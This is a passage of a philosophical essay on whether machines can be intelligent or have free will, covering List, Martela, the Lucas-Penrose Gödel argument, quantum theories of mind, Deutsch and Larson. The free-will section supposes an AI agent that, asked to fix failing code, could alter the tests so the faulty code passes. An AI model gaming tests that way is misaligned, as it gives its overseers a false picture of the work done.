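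Suppose an AI agent has two ways to repair a piece of software, and the seed of a pseudorandom generator determines which one it chooses. The seed is part of the machine's complete state, but it isn't part of the agent's goals or information. Two runs could begin with the same goals and information and end differently, even though the machine's complete state determined both.

Someone who knew Ann was in physical state 3 would know she was going to order coffee. The branching may therefore show only that a description of Ann leaves things out. McCarthy remarked that superhuman Martians could calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics, while a human player might only narrow it down to two. On this view, the program has two possible moves only in the sense that the human player doesn't know which it will make.

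List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that physics is the wrong level at which to look for options. Unemployment isn't a concept in quantum mechanics either, but it is real, and economists need it in their explanations. Suppose two taxi drivers take List to two different stations on two different days. In practice nobody could say in purely physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but we can easily explain them by saying that each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there. List argues that if our best explanations of behaviour need agents with options, and nothing else in science conflicts with this, we should accept that the options are real.

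The taxi example is good evidence for beliefs and intentions, but weaker evidence for options. The explanation would work just as well if each driver had been bound to take the route he took and merely thought he could have taken another. List answers that economists distinguish the options people have from the ones they notice, so economists can't mean only imagined options. But when an economist says that a shopper had the option of buying either of two phones, this may mean only that both were in the shop and she could afford them, not that, given everything about her, she might have bought either.

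Other critics argue that physical determinism does carry over to the level of the agent. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions that List accepts, and argues that in this model physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example involving an atomic slit to argue that physical details affect what an agent can do. They clearly do in some everyday cases. If a speck of grit has jammed a lock, Ann can't open the door, even if no ordinary description of her and her surroundings would mention the grit. List could add the grit to the description because it stops her from acting. But then he needs a reason to leave out the microscopic detail that separates state 1 from state 3, since it also stops her from acting, in this case from ordering coffee.

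This objection may well defeat List's account of alternative possibilities, but it matters less to whether machines can be intelligent. According to the third condition, Ann's intention makes the difference to what she orders, so the branching has to happen before she forms the intention. Some detail outside her beliefs and desires then leads her to form one intention and not the other. List denies that this makes her choice a matter of luck, because she endorses the drink she picks and her intention brings about the order. He may be right, but, as with Leo's decision whether to lie, the branching doesn't help her choose well.

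### A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent

List denies that a thermostat has free will, even though it appears to meet all three conditions. It registers that the room is too cold, it has a target temperature, and it can switch the heating on or leave it off. If it had not registered the cold, it would not have switched the heating on, and it would switch it on again on another cold day. But List thinks we should attribute free will to something only when treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. We can explain a thermostat completely as a simple mechanical device, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing.

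List says the same about a chess program, and here he disagrees with McCarthy. McCarthy says a chess program has a small amount of free will because it evaluates the legal moves and plays the best one. List points out that we could also describe the program as a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next. This description doesn't mention goals or choices, and he thinks it explains the program about equally well.

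McCarthy has the better case here. The fixed rule exists, but nobody could write it out as a table for the whole game. In practice, we would state the rule by saying that the program plays whichever move scores best by a certain measure, which again describes it as making a choice. List admits in a footnote that someone might argue this. Kasparov could not have worked out Deep Blue's moves from its circuits, but he could expect it to take a piece he left undefended. If the test is whether talk of choice helps explain what a machine does, a strong chess program comes much closer to passing than a thermostat does.

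A current AI agent is a stronger candidate. Suppose somebody asks a language model to repair a program that fails its tests, and lets it read files, make changes and run the tests. The agent has to keep track of what the program does and what is going wrong. It can correct the faulty code, or it can alter the tests so that the faulty code passes. An engineer can check for causal control by telling the agent to leave the tests alone and seeing whether its behaviour changes. She can also reword the request, or give the agent a similar program, and see whether it still pursues the same goal. She can restore the agent to exactly the same earlier state and change one thing, which nobody can do with a person.

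An agent that passed would have causal control, at least over this kind of task. We would also have good reason to explain its behaviour by its goals and information, because tracing billions of calculations would not tell us why it altered the tests. List says that if a system is too complex for any other kind of explanation to be practical, the reason for attributing free will to people applies to it too. The free will would belong to the whole choosing system that the computer runs, not to the physical computer, just as it belongs to a person rather than a brain.

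Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that we should therefore see their agency as a collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List answers that a system could have free will while it is making choices and none while it is waiting, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Somebody would still have given the drone its job, but doing it would take considerable initiative.

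### Martela's claim

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's conditions to two agents in 2025. One was Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game *Minecraft*, setting its own goals and learning new skills. The other was Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. According to a news release by Hudson, his paper concludes that such agents have "functional free will". The Debrief reports that he thinks both meet all three conditions, and that to understand and predict the latest AI agents, we have to assume they have free will.

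Martela invented Spitenik and could give it whatever abilities he liked, so it adds little as evidence. The claim about existing machines therefore rests mostly on Voyager, which shows that an agent can pursue goals flexibly in a complicated environment. But Minecraft is a game, and people might predict Voyager's behaviour quite well by assuming that it has goals, without also assuming that it could have done otherwise.

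List agrees with much of this, but he asks what an AI system would need in order to have free will and does not try to settle whether any existing system has it. He also rejects Martela's distinction between functional free will and physical free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter the physical course of events. List thinks that free will exists only at the level of agents, in people as much as in machines, whereas the distinction may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind.

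### Is this really free will?

Many people will feel that the three conditions leave out what they care about, perhaps being the ultimate source of one's actions or controlling everything that formed one's character. List replies that nobody has that much control and courts do not require it. A judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker by asking whether the person chose and controlled the act. The three conditions distinguish these cases in the same way, so they are strong enough for that purpose.

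List thinks moral responsibility requires the ability to think about right and wrong as well as free will. This may answer people who suspect that his definition is too weak because it would make machines morally responsible. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but we don't put them on trial. A machine that met the three conditions might also not deserve blame for anything. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes Martela as saying that the people who develop AI should know enough moral philosophy to teach it to choose well in difficult situations.

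A more specific doubt is whether language models have beliefs at all. A model may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, and critics say that it only produces words that are statistically likely to follow. List quotes a reply by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict words might still develop accurate beliefs about the world, because they would help it to predict. They regard this as largely a matter for experiment. That seems right, and the answer may vary from task to task. If a small change of wording makes an agent abandon its goal, it fails List's second test for control in that kind of case, but it might pass comfortably when repairing software. People's opinions also shift with the wording of a question, though their beliefs about what they are currently trying to do usually don't.

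Incompatibilists reject this approach because, if determinism is true, everything a person or a machine does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, which nobody can change. Compatibilists who say that we could still do otherwise generally have to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws are. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers are unwilling to accept this, and it challenges the claim that newer approaches such as List's avoid the problem.

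Even if incompatibilism is true, it doesn't show that machines can't be intelligent. If determinism is true, people lack free will as much as machines do. If it is false, a machine could also contain undetermined events, such as the decay of Turing's radium. Incompatibilists correctly object that chance is not control. Agent causation might turn chance into control, but it seems to add nothing to how well anyone reasons.

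If compatibilists such as McCarthy are right about what free will is, the second premise is false for free will, because programmers have known for decades how to make a computer compare the results of its actions and choose between them. List sets a higher standard, which learned systems are the most likely to meet. Nobody wrote the procedures by which these systems choose, so a critic could insist that nobody knows how to program free will of List's kind. But if any of them meets his conditions, people have built something with a capacity they did not know how to program, and the third premise is false.

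## The case from mathematics that insight cannot be programmed at all

The second premise is that nobody knows how to program the missing capacity, which leaves open whether somebody will find out. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made the much stronger claim that mathematical insight is not computable, so no program could ever have it. They based their argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which Polanyi had used against Turing in Manchester.

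### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all so precise that a computer could list the axioms and check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, for any consistent formal system F that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a true sentence that F cannot prove. Logicians write F ⊢ S for "F proves S" and F ⊬ S for "F does not prove S". If G(F) is Gödel's sentence for F, the theorem is:

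If F is consistent, then F ⊬ G(F), and G(F) is true.

Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns a claim about what F can prove into a claim about whole numbers. One such claim, G(F), amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F did prove G(F), it would also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is only arithmetic. That would contradict G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), and since that is what G(F) states, G(F) is true.

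F is strong enough to prove part of this about itself. If Con(F) is the sentence stating that F is consistent, then F proves Con(F) → G(F), where the arrow means "if … then". So a consistent F cannot prove Con(F), because it would then prove G(F) as well. This is Gödel's second theorem, and it is a serious problem for Lucas's argument.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

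1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. With enough time and paper, someone could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system F.
2. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of F.
3. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine can't produce G(F) as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true.
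5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and no machine of this kind is a complete model of the person's mind.

The argument works for any machine, so Lucas concluded that minds are not machines. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he then finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but this produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even if the opponent adds a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever, the enlarged system still has a finite description, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas argued that a random element doesn't help either. It could determine which theorem the machine proves next, but if it also allowed invalid steps, the machine would prove falsehoods.

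Turing had discussed this objection in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine will fail on some questions, but noted that people often give wrong answers too. He added that defeating one machine is only a "petty triumph", since another machine might have got the answer right. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, and a single difference shows that they are not. This is a fair reply, but it makes his conclusion rather narrow. Lucas expected machines to outdo people one day in nearly every respect.

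It also makes the argument hard to use in support of the first premise. Most people have never followed Gödel's proof and are intelligent anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that Coder made a similar point in 1969, saying that Lucas had at most shown that a few competent logicians are not machines. Lucas answered that nobody is a machine, and that this is just more obvious in the logicians' case. He may be right, but then the ability to recognise Gödel sentences is only a symptom of whatever makes people intelligent. He would need a further argument that a machine without that ability must be less intelligent in other ways.

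### Knowing that the system is consistent

The fourth step has a more basic problem. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, a person must know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation, before Lucas published the argument.

People can be wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. The German logician Gottlob Frege built a system of arithmetic on principles that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction. If someone had shown Frege the Gödel sentence for his system a year earlier, he could have followed the reasoning correctly and declared the sentence true because he mistakenly believed the system was consistent.

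Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that familiar systems of arithmetic are consistent, including a proof by Gerhard Gentzen. But Gentzen's proof uses assumptions from outside the system, and a sceptic can ask whether those are consistent. Lucas's argument also has to work for the system that supposedly describes a whole human mind, and nobody can check from outside their own mind whether that system is consistent.

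Lucas answered, among other things, that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, and that informal arguments for it can be good even though no formal proof is possible. But we could program a machine to make the same assumption about its own reasoning. It would have no proof of its consistency, but Lucas has no proof of his either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) still describes people's uncertainty about the soundness of their own reasoning as a core objection to the argument.

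*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the idea that machines have a blind spot here. It argues that Con(F) asserts more than consistency requires, and that Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers, can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert intended. Gödel's theorem still holds, since Peano arithmetic can't prove Con(F) or G(F) for itself. But if the argument is right, Lucas can no longer say that only a mind can confirm that its own reasoning is consistent.

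### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to an inconsistent system, which can prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas objected that such a machine would produce any statement at all, while people are selective about what they assert. He argued that people contradict themselves by mistake and take back one of the statements when they notice.

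A machine with a contradiction in its principles could go a long time without asserting nonsense, contrary to what this objection assumes. The contradiction in Frege's principles went unnoticed for years, and he never concluded that 1 equals 2. Some logics also prevent a contradiction from implying every other statement, which limits its effects.

Turing gave a better version of the reply in his 1947 lecture. He said that theorems like Gödel's imply that an infallible machine can't also be intelligent, but don't establish how intelligent a fallible machine might be. Lucas thought that a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, but a simple example suggests that he was wrong.

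Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide every statement of the form "this computation never stops". But a program can eventually get each one right if it is allowed to revise its answers. It works through the list of all computations and at first marks each statement as true. It also runs all the computations, a few steps at a time, and changes the mark to false whenever one stops. It makes at most one mistake about each computation and eventually corrects it. For a consistent system F, G(F) is equivalent to the statement that a search for a contradiction in F never stops, so the program will mark this statement as true and never change the mark.

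The program has no insight and can't determine which of its assertions it will never withdraw. But it shows that a computer can get closer and closer to a set of truths that no computer could list without error. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the assertions the program never withdraws, because no mechanical procedure could list exactly those.

### Not knowing one's own program

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that nobody can write down the Gödel sentence of a system without knowing in detail what the system is. If a human mind is a machine, its program may be too complicated for any human to understand. So Lucas might be a machine and never find his own Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find it. Even if they did, he would still have to know that the system was consistent,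 which is harder.

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. He seems to have preferred the first possibility, but he did not think his theorem established it. Penrose (1996), in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, discusses a machine that Gödel could not rule out, which would prove exactly the theorems that people can recognise as true. People might even find such a machine by experiment, but they could never prove it reliable.

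This possibility matters for the argument's third premise. If such a machine exists, nobody could write its program from a full understanding of why it works, but somebody might still find the program by trial and error, which is closer to how people make learned systems. So even if Gödel's theorem limits what people can design and prove correct, it doesn't follow that it limits what they can build.

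The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can accept it, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This suggests that anything able to make statements, whether or not it is a machine, will have trouble with some statements about itself. It hardly shows that Lucas has a different kind of mind from his readers.

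### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He focused more on the methods of proof that people could, in principle, recognise as valid than on individual mathematicians. His simpler conclusion is that mathematicians do not decide what is true by following an algorithm that anyone could know to be sound, meaning that it produces only truths. The conclusion is plausible, and Penrose was struck that none of the nine critics he was answering disputed it. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound, or one that is slightly unsound.

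The second book contains an argument meant to exclude these possibilities. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it much more interesting than the first, and complained that most people had ignored it. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my methods of mathematical proof:

1. I trust my methods, so if I am F, then F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too.
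3. So if I am F, G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, from the assumption that I am F, that G(F′) is true. F′ contains that assumption and all my methods, so it should be able to prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

F is supposed to be sound because its methods are mine and I trust them, so the argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F and check that it is consistent. Chalmers thought this was the weak point, because the assumption that I know I am sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction doesn't show that I am not a computer.

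Penrose answered that the trouble arises only if a reasoner trusts itself about every kind of statement. He restricted the trust to statements that a particular computation never stops, and described a reasoner that could believe without paradox that it was always right about those. That reasoner was not a computer, but the example showed that trusting oneself isn't always contradictory. Even so, the restriction doesn't establish that human mathematicians are completely reliable about such statements, and the first step of the argument fails if they are not.

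Mathematicians do make mistakes that go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood did not find the error until 1890. Penrose replied that such mistakes can be corrected, and that he was talking about the ideal mathematicians aim for. He admitted that one might reasonably think of mathematicians as computers aiming at an ideal no computer can reach, but he wondered how they could then recognise the ideal or get nearer to it. The program that withdraws its mistakes is at least a partial answer, since it gets nearer to such an ideal without recognising it.

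Penrose also considered learned systems, which he called "bottom-up". He accepted that training a robot with artificial neural networks might produce something almost unimaginably complicated, but he thought the people who built it could use their knowledge of the training procedure to work out the formal system behind its mathematics. He was right in the sense that anyone with a language model's training program, data and random seed could, in principle, reproduce the model and list everything it would assert. But they would be no closer to knowing whether those assertions were consistent, and without knowing that, they could not conclude that the formal system's Gödel sentence was true.

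### Quantum effects in the brain

If human understanding is not computable, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose thought this required new physics. An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough, because it can't compute anything that other computers couldn't compute eventually, though it can solve some problems much faster. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, rejects quantum explanations of the mind.

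In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one definite state after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is a constant of nature and E measures the gravitational difference between the states. Superpositions involving more matter collapse sooner. He suspected that no computation could reproduce the result. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, he suggested that these collapses occur in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, and that each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience.

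The main physical objection is that the brain is too warm and wet. A superposition survives only while its surroundings carry away no information about it. Physicists call its destruction by the surroundings decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long decoherence would take in the brain. When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane. If the neuron were both firing and not firing, all those ions would be both inside and outside, and a collision between one of them and a nearby molecule would destroy the superposition. Tegmark also calculated the decoherence time for an electrical disturbance in two places at once along a microtubule. Both times were far shorter than the hundredth of a second to a second that speech and thought take.

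Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed with Tegmark about neurons but said that he had criticized the wrong model of microtubules. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, the protein units of a microtubule are in a superposition of shapes, so their atomic nuclei need to be in two places separated by only about a ten-millionth of the distance Tegmark had used. A smaller distance makes a superposition last longer. They also argued that ordered water around the microtubules might protect it. *Quantum Models of Mind* reports a separate calculation for microtubules, with two different results.

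| Calculation | Superposition | Survival time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | Disturbance at two places in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Protein units in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, with protection from ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule, under two models of its surroundings | 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁹ |

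The estimated times for microtubules differ by as much as a factor of a million billion, so they depend heavily on what each calculation assumes. The defenders' longest times would be enough for the original theory, which needed about 25 thousandths of a second, but they depend on the protective water. Penrose and Hameroff later allowed much faster collapses, which would require a far larger superposition. Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that a collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds would require about 10¹⁵ protein units in superposition together, instead of about 2 × 10¹⁰.

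Defenders can now also cite experiments. Wiest (2025, *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*) reports that rats took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane after his laboratory gave them a drug that binds to microtubules. Other researchers have found quantum optical effects in microtubules at room temperature, and evidence that anaesthetics weaken these effects. The rat experiment is good evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. But microtubules also carry materials inside neurons, so an effect on anaesthesia need not involve a superposition. Ma and Wang note that most of the evidence for quantum effects comes from outside the living brain, and they consider it highly uncertain whether Penrose's condition for collapse could ever hold in neurons.

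None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is non-computable. Even a long-lasting superposition in a living brain would not show non-computability, because a computer can calculate what existing quantum theory predicts, though perhaps extremely slowly. Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that nobody had yet discovered the non-computable theory he needed. In a 2024 conversation, which the physics institute FQxI posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he said he still believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

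### Machines that prove theorems

A machine could prove a famous theorem without refuting Lucas or Penrose. A proof from standard axioms is a derivation in a formal system, which is what they said machines could produce. So the AI systems that solved long-open problems in 2026 did nothing that Gödel's theorem rules out. To refute Lucas on his own terms, a machine would have to recognise the Gödel sentence of the system that describes the machine itself. Nobody could set this test for a language model, because nobody can write that system down in a usable form or show that it is consistent, and nobody could set it for a person either.

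Penrose expected more failures than the theorem implies. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagined a robot that discusses advanced mathematics with its maker, but he later wrote that he did not believe a computer could really manage such easy, intelligent-sounding conversation. He thought sensitive questioning would, at least in most cases, expose a computer's lack of understanding. Chatbots now hold such conversations every day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that they discuss even Gödel's theorem better than most people do. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, adds that nobody had to build in a special ability for chatbots to reason about themselves, since this ability came from the same training as everything else. He allows that Penrose could be right about consciousness.

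A defender could say that the understanding came from the people whose writing the models learned from. Penrose similarly argued that when a computer only looks up stored answers, whoever stored them had to know which were correct. That would explain how a model can repeat a known proof, but not how it can solve a problem that nobody had solved. If creative mathematics requires insight, then either machines have that insight or it is computable.

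Some mathematicians now see the value of their work in the understanding it gives people. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its "residue". This view may give people a good reason to go on doing mathematics, but it doesn't require human understanding to be non-computable, and it no longer includes the prediction that machines would fail to find the proofs.

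Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own and do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. But he also required that nobody could predict its behaviour, even in principle, from its parts and their initial state, and he would then have stopped calling it a machine. He expected these two features to occur together. Language models learn to do intelligent things that nobody programmed into them, yet anyone who copies a model and its random seed exactly can predict its answers by running the copy.

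## The case that intelligence must be understood before it can be built

If human intelligence is computable, some program would give a computer the same intelligence, but people might be unable to find that program until they understand what intelligence is. The physicist David Deutsch has argued this for years, and so, in different ways, have the computer scientist Erik Larson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI. None of them thinks intelligent machines are impossible. They defend the third premise, that nobody can build what nobody knows how to program, and conclude that someone must first discover something about thinking.

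### Deutsch on explanations

Deutsch set out his view in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with all the mental abilities of a person, must be possible because of universality. By this he means that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone wants. Turing had assumed that a brain's behaviour is computable, but Deutsch thinks this follows from the laws of physics. Penrose can reject this argument because he expects future physics to include something that no computer can imitate.

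Yet Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He blamed bad philosophy, not slow computers or ignorance of the brain. He thought that explanatory knowledge, or knowledge of why things are as they are, sets people apart, and that most AI researchers were wrong about where it comes from. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations, criticise the guesses, and keep the ones that survive, rather than extracting theories from observations.

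One of Deutsch's examples is the calendar. For years, every date he saw began with 19, but he wasn't surprised when dates began to start with 20, because he knew how calendars work. Somebody who only extended the pattern would have got this wrong. The example is less damaging to learning from data than it looks. A system that had learned only from a list of dates in the 1900s would make the same mistake, but one that had also learned from history books, or from text about how people number the years, would not.

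In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that even prehistoric people needed explanatory knowledge to learn from one another. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Deutsch says Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to fit evidence, can't produce such a guess. It can only shift confidence among existing guesses.

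He is right about the rule. But a program can also generate the list, for instance by going through every possible hypothesis, starting with the shortest. This would take far too long, so it leaves unexplained how people come up with good guesses so quickly.

Deutsch thinks it plausible that we lack just "a single idea", though a very good one. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasons that the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This doesn't quite follow, because those differences may work only in combination with everything that humans and chimpanzees share. The argument also creates a problem for his view that intelligence must be understood before it can be built. If a small change to an ape's brain was enough, a small change to an existing program might be enough too, and somebody could stumble on it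 without a theory.

### No way to specify the program

Programmers usually begin with a specification of what output a program should give for each input. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, should turn 100 into 212. In *Creative blocks*, the full version of his essay, Deutsch says that nobody can specify the special ability of human brains this way. Suppose we want a program to come up with a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. We could list acceptable explanations and check whether the program produces one of them, but that explanation would not be new, because we would have had to think of it ourselves to write the list.

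Deutsch argues against evolving the program instead. An evolutionary algorithm makes many random variations on a program, scores each one, and then varies the best. It may have to score millions of candidates, so the scoring has to be automatic. But the obvious test, the Turing Test, needs a judge who can think, and to automate the judge we would already need the program we were looking for. Deutsch also sees no reason to expect that a program which keeps human judges guessing for longer is any closer to being a person. He concludes that anyone trying to build an AGI must give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

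In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch gives another reason for doubting that blind variation can match thought. Evolution moves in small steps, and every step has to leave an organism that can survive. Limbs could turn into wings this way, but no species could evolve a system for deflecting asteroids, because half of such a system is useless and the need for it arises only once in millions of years. An engineer can jump straight to a new design for an aeroplane's tail. If she had to get there by tiny changes, most of the aeroplanes in between wouldn't fly. She can also think of making the wings out of paper and reject the idea without building them.

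Deutsch also thinks it would be deeply immoral to evolve people from simulated apes. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested stopping the simulation as soon as a general intelligence appeared. Deutsch replied that there would be no clear moment to stop it. He believes our ancestors first used creativity just to learn their elders' customs, so the simulated creatures could suffer for generations before they did anything to show they were people. This is a good reason not to run the experiment, but it is not evidence that the experiment would fail.

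The argument about judges has turned out to be the easiest to get around. Training a language model to predict text requires no test for intelligence, only a measure of error. The training program takes something a person wrote and has the model give a probability to each word that might come next. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of p, its error is:

error = −log₂ p

A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has an error of 1, and a model that gave it one in a thousand has an error of about 10. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. People with minds wrote the text, but scoring takes only arithmetic, so nobody has to judge whether the model is thinking. If following an explanation makes its next sentence easier to predict, a model may learn to follow explanations just because this lowers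 its error.

Deutsch could answer that such training rewards a model for predicting explanations that people already have, not for creating new ones. That is true of prediction, but developers can also reward a model for solving problems without specifying the answers, as long as they have a way to check them. A computer can check a formal proof without having a copy of it in advance. It can also compare a proposed theory of dark matter with astronomers' measurements, though this check is less reliable because a bad explanation may fit the measurements.

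Like evolution, training proceeds in small steps and could get stuck where no small change helps. But these steps change the model's internal numbers, and once trained, the model can suggest paper wings in a single sentence. By Deutsch's own account, evolution's small steps produced creatures that can take large ones.

### Choosing what to want

Deutsch also objects to training towards an objective because people choose their own objectives. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he says that an AGI could learn to win at chess but could also decide not to win. It might play for the most interesting position, or get bored and invent a different game. Programmers have improved chess programs by confining them ever more closely to lines of play that are likely to win, so he thinks that progress in chess has led away from AGI. He wants a program capable of disobedience. He admits that testing for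 disobedience is strange, since a pupil who passes a compulsory exam in it has done as she was told.

By 2025, this was central to his account. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not mechanically turning them into actions. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from the same year, he gives the example of a gardener who has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps revising it as she works. Adding 357 to 753, by contrast, is mindless because the objective is completely defined. He finds language models very useful and thinks they may have doubled his writing speed, but he calls their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI.

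The way people now use AI offers some support for this. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a series of discoveries, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If thinking is mainly deciding which problems are worth attention, then humans still do much of it.

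However, solving a problem that someone else chose can take a great deal of intelligence, as when an engineer designs a bridge for a client. A program may also be able to choose among goals. Voyager, the agent that Martela discussed, picked its own goals in *Minecraft*. Deutsch would probably say that its designers gave it the underlying aim of exploring the game. But people did not choose their most basic desires either, so he needs to explain what makes human choices different.

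It has also become less clear what would prove Deutsch wrong. When Sana's interviewers asked what would be a sign of progress towards AGI, he said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine. If so, no machine's performance could count against the third premise until somebody had the theory that the premise says we need. Later that year he accepted a demanding test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. That position is better because, as Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) objected to his original essay, practice may come before high theory.

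### Larson on abduction

Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), identifies the missing capacity as abduction, which means guessing at an explanation for what one has observed. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, described it roughly like this:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be unsurprising.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

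Larson contrasts this with two other kinds of inference, which The Critic's *The limits of logic* illustrates with examples. A man who knows that all men are mortal can conclude by deduction that he is mortal. If every squirrel he has met was smaller than him, he can conclude by induction that all squirrels are. If he wakes to a wet lawn and suspects that it rained, he is using abduction. His conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, as it would in deduction, because somebody may have left a sprinkler on. He also isn't just generalising from past lawns, because he would suspect a burst pipe if the water were coming out of the ground. He has picked one or two likely causes from an unlimited number of possibilities.

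Larson claims that AI has mechanised deduction and induction but not abduction, which he says nobody has any idea how to program. Researchers tried in the 1980s and 1990s with abductive logic programming, but he told TechTalks, for its article *Abductive inference*, that those systems only reformulated a kind of deduction. Typically, the programmer had to declare beforehand which statements could serve as explanations, and the program worked out which of them would imply the observation. It could choose rain over a sprinkler as an explanation only if the programmer had declared both.

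A review from the Independent Institute reduces the book to two premises and a conclusion: human-level intelligence requires abductive inference, no one knows how to program abductive inference, and therefore computers don't have human-level intelligence. This conclusion is more modest than the claim that nobody can build an intelligent machine, and it fits the book. According to Law & Liberty, Larson doesn't dispute that true AI is possible, only that it is inevitable. But even the modest conclusion needs a version of the third premise, to rule out the possibility that a computer has acquired abduction without anyone programming it.

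The reviewer objected that nobody is clear about how people use abduction, or even about what the word means. This makes the second premise easy to accept, but it also makes it hard to show that a machine lacks abduction except by looking at what it does. A language model told about a wet lawn will suggest rain, a sprinkler, dew or a leak, and will revise its answer if told that the street is dry. An AI agent repairing software has to do something similar. The failed test is the surprising fact, and the agent has to guess, without a list of candidate faults, which of many thousands of lines could have caused it.

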